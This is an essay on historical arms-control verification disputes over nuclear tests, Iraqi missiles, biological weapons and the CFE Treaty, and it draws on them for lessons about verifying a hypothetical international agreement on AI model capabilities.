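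According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They proposed that each country set off one nuclear explosion and that both sides measure its yield on site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said that the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use.

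In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It let each side take on-site measurements of the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and record large tests at seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The two sides had little time to use the protocol, because the Semipalatinsk test site closed in 1991 and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

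The experiment worked partly because the two sides were arguing about a physical property that both could measure. The rock beneath a test site stays the same from one explosion to the next, so a few calibration explosions can improve the estimates for many other tests in the same area. AI models change much faster, which makes joint calibration of AI tests harder. The experiment was also reciprocal and concerned future measurements, so Moscow did not have to confess to anything and Washington did not have to withdraw its accusation. Russia's display of a closed missile canister in 2019 had none of these advantages.

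Politics mattered too. American seismologists had been publishing evidence for a larger correction since the early 1970s, but the joint experiment came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and both governments wanted an agreement.

### The panel on Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile

In Iraq's case, inspectors made the decision. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. By early 2003, the United States was preparing to invade, and the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, was checking whether Iraq had disarmed. The weapons it examined included a new missile, the Al Samoud 2.

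Iraq declared that several test flights had gone beyond 150 kilometres, and Blix told the Council in January that the longest had reached 183. Iraqi officials said the missiles had flown too far because they were much lighter without warheads or guidance systems (PBS, 2003). The argument was physically reasonable, and the Council's resolution did not specify what load a missile should carry in a range test.

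The test flights could not settle that argument, so Blix asked outside experts to assess what the missile could do. China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States each nominated experts, who met in New York on 10 and 11 February. Russia's nominee could not attend. The panel concluded unanimously that both declared versions of the missile could fly farther than 150 kilometres. UN News' *UN to order Iraq to destroy banned missiles* (2003) notes that the panel based this finding on data Iraq had provided.

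The missile's width helps to explain the result. According to a United Nations (2003) report, Iraq had widened the body from 500 to 760 millimetres. For a given length, a missile's propellant capacity grows with the square of its diameter, so the wider body could hold (760 ÷ 500)², or about 2.3 times as much. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate by the missile expert Robert Schmucker that the wider missile could fly nearly twice as far as the narrower version. A warhead would shorten the flight.

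The panel distinguished between suspicious items. According to *Report by Hans Blix*, the text of his February statement to the Council, the experts found that Iraq could use rebuilt casting chambers to make motors for missiles with ranges well above 150 kilometres, so the chambers remained banned. The experts also judged that a new test stand could handle engines more powerful than those in the Al Samoud 2, but Blix reported that nobody had yet linked it to banned activity.

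Blix then ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March, along with their warheads, engines and production machinery. Iraq agreed "in principle" but called the decision unjustified, according to a translation of its letter that Reuters reported. It destroyed four missiles on the first day. When the inspectors were about to leave, just before the invasion, it had destroyed 72 of an estimated 100 to 120.

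The panel settled the missile's status without persuading Iraq. Iraq could dispute the conclusion, but it could hardly reject data it had supplied. The finding was also hard to dismiss as an American pretext, because experts from France, Germany and China, whose governments opposed an invasion, had agreed with it. But Iraq obeyed because the Security Council had given it no veto and an army was gathering on its border. A panel would have less power over a state that was free to leave an ordinary treaty. Iraq's compliance also did not prevent the invasion, since the dispute over its weapons went well beyond this missile.

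### Zero yield and the accusation against China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the threshold at zero yield. Its negotiators understood it to ban any explosion that produces a supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Countries may still carry out subcritical experiments, which don't reach that point. A zero limit avoids arguments over whether a test was 140 kilotons or 160, but an explosion can break it and still be far too small for seismologists to identify.

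On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. An American compliance report in 2019 had only raised concerns.

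DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later put the event's magnitude at 2.75, based on data from a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion.

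The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, said on the day of the accusation that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement as a rebuttal. But the network can reliably identify only nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so it could have missed the smaller, muffled test that Washington alleged.

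The CTBTO added on 17 February that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the 500-tonne level, and that it could not confidently determine their cause from those data alone. Its published coordinates put them about 60 kilometres apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, notes that both were well over 100 kilometres from Lop Nur. These details fit poorly with the single explosion at the test site that Yeaw described, although seismologists can't locate such weak signals precisely.

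Independent researchers could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the region at the right time. Its P waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side, and explosions often produce this pattern. But an earthquake recorded by only one good station can look similar, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test but described the public evidence as inconclusive.

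A magnitude of 2.75 is consistent with several kinds of event. The Semipalatinsk formula converts it to a yield of about 5 tons, but this is a rough extrapolation because most nuclear tests there were much larger. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal could therefore have come from a muffled explosion of roughly 100 to 200 tons. It could also have come from about 5 tons of ordinary explosive in solid rock, or from an earthquake. Better calibration would narrow the range of yields, but a zero limit bans any nuclear yield, so the main question is whether the event was nuclear at all.

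The treaty provides ways to investigate disputed events, but only once it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 specific states, nine of which, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The means of settling disputes under the 1974 treaty also depended on a missing ratification, but in this case neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The suspicion had some basis, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before describing the alleged Chinese test.

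By September 2026 the two governments were holding confidential talks about China's nuclear arsenal, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Trevithick reports that at the end of that month the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. The experiment may improve American monitoring, but it was not a joint measurement at both countries' sites, as the 1988 explosions were. China has little more reason to accept the results than Latter had to accept the Soviet figure in 1960.

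## What happens when the line is drawn by purpose, as for biological weapons?

A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine needs the same bacterium, and much of the same equipment, as one that grows it for a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention separates the two by purpose, so governments can agree on everything inside a laboratory and still disagree about how to classify it. That makes these disputes harder to resolve than the one over China's alleged nuclear test of 2020, where better evidence could settle whether the test happened.

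### What Article I bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, according to UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a guide from a United Nations disarmament centre. In Article I the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccination does.) They also give up weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". Specialists call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. The article does not list forbidden germs or set a limit in grams.

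Under this rule, a research institute may keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine. If it grew the same strain by the tonne, it would have to explain why vaccine work required so much. Even the few vials would be illegal if its staff meant to release them over a city.

The main argument for this wording is that it does not go out of date. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to engineered bacteria even though nobody had made one when the convention opened for signature. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the convention, pointed to recent reports of viruses designed with AI and never seen in nature. The convention already forbids making such a virus for a weapon. A list of banned germs would have needed an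 amendment to cover it, and would also have stopped useful work such as testing anthrax vaccines, which requires anthrax.

Because the Biological Weapons Convention draws the line by purpose, a laboratory can go from lawful to unlawful with no change to its tanks, microbes or staff. The negotiators left out inspections, which the Soviet Union would not have accepted at the time. A government that suspected a violation could only consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

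### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. American agencies thought spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was believable because anthrax had long occurred in the region's livestock, and some animals south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988, Soviet physicians presented their account in the United States. Several of the researchers who later wrote *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) heard it and found it plausible, but wanted more evidence.

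The team was able to work in the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list the government had compiled to compensate relatives. They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. For 60 of them, the location was within a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April.

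Animals had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind blew along this line for most of 2 April, but in fewer than 2 percent of readings during the rest of the month. Bad meat would not have sickened people and sheep along the path of one day's wind. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the release to a clogged exhaust filter that staff had removed and not replaced.

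This evidence established the leak but not a violation. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine, which Article I allows. Meselson and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be learned" what work was being done there.

Even estimating the size of the release did not settle that question. The team based its estimate on a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers had died. Experiments on monkeys and an American estimate for humans suggested that inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half the people exposed, but that susceptibility varies so much that nine spores would kill 2 percent. For each worker to inhale nine spores, about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams, would have had to escape. Using data from less sensitive monkeys and assuming that everyone is equally susceptible gave a figure 150 times as large, or nearly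 a gram. Either amount could have come from a weapons plant or from a laboratory exposing animals to airborne spores to test a vaccine.

The estimate also shows why a limit in grams would do little good. A limit low enough to prevent another leak like the one at Sverdlovsk would probably stop ordinary vaccine research, and because bacteria multiply, a sample under the limit can soon grow past it.

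In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". That year Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) read the strain's DNA from the tissue of two victims and found no sign of genetic engineering. They treat Compound 19 as part of the Soviet weapons programme, but the DNA could not have proved this, because a weapon maker and a vaccine researcher can use the same natural strain.

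### British and American visits to Soviet laboratories

The strongest evidence about purpose came from people who had worked in the programme. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He had worked for Biopreparat, which the Soviet Union set up in 1973 as a civilian cover for weapons work. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what they had learned, and he invited them to visit.

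David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The two sides first had to agree on which sites to visit, for how long and under what conditions, and the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes. At Obolensk their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said that test chambers built for explosions were used for agricultural projects and that the milling machines were used to grind salt.

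Inspectors can sometimes infer a facility's purpose from features that its stated work does not easily explain. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites. British and American teams visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they found such features, including large production lines in hardened buildings, stricter containment than current projects needed, and space for filling weapons.

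The inference works less well for old equipment. When a Soviet team visited American sites in December 1991, it saw derelict filling lines and storage bunkers from a programme the United States had ended in 1969. The team said the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly considers this claim an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations, but a disused filling line looks much the same whether its owner has abandoned it or is keeping it in reserve.

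The parties also argued over what counted as a site. Two of the Russian plants shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations. Russia treated those organisations as separate sites and offered access only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere. It never let them into its military laboratories, and the process collapsed.

Russia's return visits had a lasting effect on American industry. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and agreed to admit a Russian team only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The process was easier for Evans Medical, a British firm that had packaged anthrax vaccine for Gulf War troops. With help from government advisers, it answered the Russians' requests and showed that it had done nothing illegal.

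### The failure of the verification protocol

From 1995 to 2001 the convention's parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) reports that the last full draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. Two of its three authors took part in the talks as diplomats. In 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. The United States rejected it in July, saying it would be ineffective, and the talks broke up in August without even an agreed report.

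According to Revill and colleagues, the United States was also concerned that inspectors might expose secret work on defences against biological weapons or take trade secrets from drug and biotechnology companies. Other countries were also obstacles. Major powers besides the United States shared some of its worries, and China, Iran, Cuba and several other states had wanted to go back to the bracketed draft.

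The claim that inspections would be ineffective had some basis, because determined hosts in Russia had delayed and misled experienced inspectors. But those inspectors still found incriminating features, and the Russian visit to Evans Medical cleared an innocent company, so a protocol could have been useful even without proving anyone's intentions.

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects: a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet, a mock germ factory, and a plan to reproduce an engineered Russian strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). The Defense Department said all three were defensive and therefore legal, but some experts thought they violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left the work out of its annual declarations to the UN, which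 made critics suspect that officials knew it was questionable. But a government might also keep defensive work secret to avoid revealing its weaknesses.

Sahl and colleagues describe Russian research that fits the newspaper's account of the strain. Scientists moved genes from a related bacterium into an anthrax vaccine strain, ostensibly to study the immune response, and produced a microbe that could overcome the standard vaccine in animals. The Americans then wanted a copy so they could defend against it. Article I permits the stated purpose of each step, and together the steps would have put vaccine-resistant anthrax in two countries' laboratories. A defender needs a dangerous strain to test whether a vaccine stops it, but a government could use the same argument to justify making any germ that an enemy might make.

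The bomblet was harder to justify, because Article I excuses germs held for protective purposes but has no such exception in its clause on weapons and delivery equipment. The United States had to argue that engineers who copy a bomb to study it have not "designed" it for hostile use, and nobody had the authority to decide whether that was right.

The parties met again in November 2001, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States. The American representative, John Bolton, accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya of running secret weapons programmes. Iran, Iraq and Libya denied it, and Iran demanded that accusers supply concrete evidence. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the United States proposed ending the protocol group's mandate for good, and the delegates suspended the meeting for a year. Rissanen remarks that Bolton's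 accusations unintentionally strengthened the case for verification, which would have given the parties a way to investigate them.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the convention in Ukrainian laboratories that received American support. The two governments replied that the laboratories did public health work. As with Compound 19, the argument was about why scientists were handling dangerous germs.

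Russia used both of the convention's procedures, starting with a formal consultative meeting under Article V in September. According to Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, a large majority of the participating states rejected the allegations in their own statements, but the meeting reached no joint conclusion because that required consensus. In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed a commission to investigate, but its draft resolution failed on 2 November for lack of votes. The United States, as a permanent member, could have vetoed the resolution anyway, just as Russia could veto any inquiry into its own laboratories.

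Most governments evidently thought the accusation baseless, but the convention gave Ukraine no official way to show that it was innocent. The same weakness had helped the Soviet Union after Sverdlovsk, when no one could compel it to admit investigators. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also defines banned weapons by their purpose, does let a party request a challenge inspection that the accused state may not refuse.

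### Where the talks stand in late 2026

In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. By the end of its ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and no state is bound by the agreed parts unless every state accepts the whole report.

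Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Russia wanted the group to consider its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad, a subject close to its 2022 complaint. Negotiators settled most of the remaining text on verification by borrowing the language of Article I, which may have made agreement easier but also brings the purpose test into the new document. Even full agreement would not create inspections, because the text only describes what a further working group would discuss.

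The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week so that a review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process could collapse without agreement.

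### Which AI evaluations raise the same problem

Wasil and colleagues conclude from this history that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. The convention relied on states to report on themselves, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme. How difficult verification would be depends partly on whether inspectors have to judge a purpose.

Many disputes over AI thresholds would not depend on purpose. In the earlier example, countries A and B disagreed about whether a model called Heron scored above 50 on a test of practice break-ins. Evaluators may measure the score badly, but it does not depend on what anyone wants to do with Heron. Purpose also doesn't affect whether a system crosses a numerical line, such as a cap on training compute, or whether a model's safeguards block a particular request.

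Purpose would matter if the agreement made an exception for defensive hacking. A security engineer and a thief look for the same flaws in a bank's software, one to repair them and the other to exploit them. A high score shows that Heron can find such flaws, but it doesn't show what users will do with them. If A and B allowed high-scoring models for defence only, they would have to examine the developer's customers, contracts and records, and could easily repeat the 2001 argument over what counts as defensive.

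It is hard to choose questions for a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons. A weapon maker and a vaccine researcher both need to know how to keep a culture alive, so a test of such questions would largely measure skill in biology, and a strict limit on the score would restrict useful models too. Questions about steps with little peaceful use, such as filling a bomblet, are closer to the concern, but they would miss a model that gave decisive help with the ordinary steps. The parties could at least have this argument once, while drafting the test, whereas under Article I they have it again over every suspicious laboratory.

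Testing could itself cause a dispute. To find out how much Heron can do, A's evaluators might remove the safeguards from a copy and train it further in hacking. They would then hold a more dangerous model than the one B's company released, and B could fairly ask whether A had built it as a test or as a weapon, the same question that arose over the American bomblet.

A purpose rule also fits a laboratory better than a general AI model. A laboratory usually has one operator, whose plans inspectors can try to uncover, while one model may serve millions of people who want different things. An agreement could forbid anyone to use AI to make a biological weapon. Like Article I, that ban would cover systems nobody has yet invented. But A and B could not use it to decide whether to restrict Heron, because Heron has no single purpose.

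## How did counting rules for conventional forces lead to disputes?

A tank is easier to classify than an anthrax laboratory because inspectors can weigh it and measure its gun without asking what its owner intends. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, relied on such measurements to limit the weapons needed for a large surprise attack. Within weeks the parties were nevertheless arguing over thousands of Soviet vehicles and guns. They agreed on what the equipment was, but the Soviet Union said most of it did not count because it belonged to the navy.

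The treaty limited five categories of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The last column of the table shows what the Soviet Union declared when it signed, according to a history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Category | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one state | Soviet declaration, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 20,694 |
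| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,828 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,330 |

### What counted as a tank

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn full circle. The empty weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable armour, so two inspectors weighing the same tank should get the same result.

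Armoured combat vehicles came in three kinds. A personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and usually has a gun of less than 20 millimetres. An infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad but has a cannon of at least 20 millimetres. A heavy armament combat vehicle weighs at least 6 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres, but fits none of the other definitions. A 15-tonne light tank therefore still counted, but as an armoured combat vehicle.

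These definitions still relied partly on purpose, since a personnel carrier had to be "designed and equipped to transport a combat infantry squad". The negotiators left less room for argument by listing existing types by name in a protocol. The Joint Consultative Group, a commission like the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, could update the list without amending the treaty.

Armies also build other vehicles on a troop carrier's chassis, and these can look almost the same from outside. The treaty called such a vehicle a "look-alike" if it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and was built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count towards the limits, but the parties had to report them. The difference could be slight. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American government commentary on the 1991 settlement, explains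 that removing the seats from one side of a Soviet MT-LB personnel carrier and welding in ammunition racks turned it into a look-alike called the MT-LB-AT.

### The Soviet divisions that joined the navy

In Vienna, the day before they signed the treaty, the parties exchanged data on their forces. The Soviet figures were far below those of 1988, and American officials told President George H. W. Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 weapons were unaccounted for. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had moved much of the equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The Soviet foreign minister had listed the transfers in a letter to Washington a month earlier. By January 1991, American intelligence had reduced the discrepancy to perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 items. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the stockpile beyond the Urals was worrying but "not illegal under the treaty",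 according to Hansard (1991).

Better information could not settle the other complaint. The Soviet high command had transferred three army divisions to naval command, and Moscow left their equipment out of its count. It also left out personnel carriers belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the numbers:

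| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

With 18 vehicles in civil defence units, this came to almost 5,500 items.

The legal dispute was about Article III, which counted "all" tanks and other listed weapons in the treaty area unless one of seven exceptions applied. The exceptions included museum pieces, vehicles awaiting export, and armoured combat vehicles held by internal security forces, but there was none for the navy. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), Moscow argued that the treaty excluded all naval forces, including ground weapons assigned to them.

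Moscow had some basis for claiming that naval forces were exempt. The mandate for the negotiations excluded them, and the negotiators agreed to spare naval infantry from routine inspections. But the negotiators also wrote a separate declaration that let each alliance keep up to 430 land-based naval aircraft outside the limits. They would hardly have needed it if everything naval was already exempt. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected Moscow's reading.

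The 933 naval tanks were only about 7 percent of the 13,150 the Soviet Union could keep under its agreed share. The principle mattered more than the number, because accepting the exemption would have let the Soviet Union exempt any division's tanks by moving the division to a different command.

In December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow, where the defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, refused to change the count. According to FAS, Woolsey replied that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that included some weapons it had first left out, such as tanks held by internal security forces, but not the naval divisions or the rocket forces' vehicles. The same day Secretary of State James Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Ratification stalled in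 the other signatory states too. The Joint Consultative Group met almost every month that winter but could decide nothing without Soviet consent.

Mikhail Gorbachev broke the deadlock in May by sending the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that Gorbachev ordered Moiseyev "not to come home without this problem being resolved", while Yazov told Moiseyev the naval divisions would disarm only over Yazov's dead body.

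### How the settlement kept both legal positions

On 14 June 1991, at a conference in Vienna, the Soviet Union accepted binding obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". It could keep the equipment in its naval units, up to the numbers it had declared, but had to hold correspondingly less elsewhere. With 933 tanks in naval units, for example, it could have only 12,217 in the rest of its forces west of the Urals, which kept the total at 13,150.

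According to the American commentary, a settlement was possible only if neither government had to give up its reading of Article III. The drafters therefore described the naval tanks as equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", a phrase they invented to avoid saying whether the treaty limited the tanks.

The terms for reductions were more exact. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 933 tanks and 1,080 artillery pieces beyond its existing obligations, and 1,725 armoured combat vehicles, of which it could convert 753 into MT-LB-AT look-alikes. It had to eliminate half of the tanks within the treaty area. When American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 was 466.5, the Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467.

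The rocket forces' carriers remained exempt from the limits as internal security equipment, but the Soviet Union promised not to add to them. American officials had some sympathy for this exemption because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became unstable. To prevent a repetition, the Soviet Union agreed that land-based equipment would in future count toward the limits "irrespective of assignment" unless the documents specifically exempted it.

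In practice the United States got nearly all the reductions it wanted, while Moscow kept its units and avoided admitting that it had been wrong. This was possible because the threshold was a total, so the Soviet Union could make up for a disputed tank by scrapping an undisputed one. The same solution would not have worked under the INF Treaty, where a single missile of a banned type was a violation. The other governments could also withhold ratification with little to lose, because the treaty had not yet come into force. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two superpowers were settling a treaty among 22 states by themselves, but all the signatories accepted the result. The treaty came into force in November 1992.

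### The flank limits

The CFE Treaty set separate limits for Europe's northern and southern edges so that neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact could mass forces there to go round the other's main defences. After the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union dissolved, the former Soviet republics divided the Soviet share, and Russia could keep 700 tanks, 580 armoured combat vehicles and 1,280 artillery pieces in active units in its flank areas. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* notes that only Russia and Ukraine faced limits on where they could put equipment within their own territory, which Moscow considered unfair.

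Russia sent troops into Chechnya, inside the southern flank, in December 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It* gives an American estimate that Russia then had 3,000 tanks and 5,500 armoured vehicles in its flank regions. The governments disagreed about the limit itself, not about what a tank was or whose tanks counted. Russia wanted a different limit, and its neighbours, especially Turkey and Norway, were wary of allowing more Russian weapons near their borders.

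In May 1996 the parties agreed to keep the original numerical limits but apply them to a smaller flank zone, so some Russian equipment no longer counted toward them. Diplomats and analysts had feared that insisting on the original terms would turn Russian opinion against the treaty and destroy it. The compromise kept Russia in the treaty but relaxed a rule for a country that was breaking it. Even so, Russia's own figures for 2007 exceeded most of the flank limits, according to the U.S. State Department's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011).

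### Why the treaty ended

In 1999, the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe signed a revised version that would have replaced the limits for each alliance with limits for each country. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty on 12 December 2007 and left it on 7 November 2023. NATO members responded by suspending the original treaty.

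Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that Russia's withdrawal notice cited NATO's enlargement, its members' failure to ratify the revised treaty, and transfers of conventional arms, presumably to Ukraine. Graef traces the treaty's collapse to a deeper failure to agree on Russia's place in Europe.

The first of the three reasons involved a counting problem, although none was a dispute over classifying a weapon. The original treaty grouped states by the alliance treaty they had signed decades earlier, so Poland's tanks still counted in the same group as Russia's after Poland joined NATO in 1999.

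Classification disputes continued. The Arms Control Association reports that in July 1997 Russia left more than 180 armoured vehicles out of its data by marking them as ambulances, which the treaty exempted. The State Department also accused Russia of reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later not reporting them at all. These complaints remained unresolved for years, but no government left the treaty over them. The dispute of 1990–91 was more dangerous because it concerned a rule that could have exempted whole divisions, but it only delayed ratification. By some estimates, the treaty contributed to the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons before it ended.

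### Counting warheads by missile type

The CFE Treaty counted vehicles one by one, which is impractical for nuclear warheads because they are hidden inside a missile's nose. Negotiators have instead used attribution rules, which assign the same number of warheads to every missile of a type. One such rule uses the largest number of warheads that any missile of that type has carried in a flight test. If a country tests a type once with ten warheads, then deploys 50 missiles of that type with three warheads each, it has deployed 150 warheads but is counted as having 500.

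Counting each missile at the most warheads it has been tested with overstates the arsenal of a country that loads fewer, but the other side can observe a flight test much more easily than it can look inside 50 missiles. The rule also limits how quickly the country could exceed the treaty by adding warheads, because the count already includes those it has room to add. It could undercount a missile that carries more warheads than it has been tested with, although few generals would trust such a weapon.

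The 1991 START agreement also limited each side to 6,000 "attributed" warheads, though inspections were still needed. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* says that Russia met the limit by December 2001, but that American inspectors sometimes had trouble confirming that its missiles carried no more than the attributed number.

### What would count as one AI model?

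An AI agreement would need attribution rules too, because nobody could test every copy and version of every model. Even if countries A and B both accepted that Heron scores 57, above their limit of 50, they would still have to decide which other models that score applies to.

Identical copies are the simplest case. Two files containing the same weights are the same model, and inspectors could confirm this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. But altering a single weight changes the hash completely, so different hashes don't prove that two models differ in any way that matters. One score should cover every identical copy, whoever holds it. The agreement would need its own version of "irrespective of assignment", or B could hand Heron to its intelligence service and argue, as Moscow did about its naval tanks, that the model no longer counted.

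Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, makes the question harder. Suppose B's company fine-tunes Heron to answer tax questions and calls the result Wren. The agreement could follow the warhead rule and give Wren the highest score that any version of Heron has achieved. This is reasonable if the company could easily restore Wren's hacking skills, just as a country could put more warheads on its missiles. The score would be unfair if the fine-tuning had permanently destroyed those skills, so B should be able to present evidence for a lower one. Wren would then resemble the look-alike vehicles, which the parties reported but did not count. The exemption should depend on how hard the change is to reverse. A filter that blocks hacking requests would be a poor basis for an exemption, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

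An inherited score also has to be treated as a minimum. A cosmetic change to a missile does not let it carry more warheads, but two weeks of training could raise Heron's score from 57 to 70. The parties would need to specify how much additional training would require a new test, perhaps by setting a limit on training compute.

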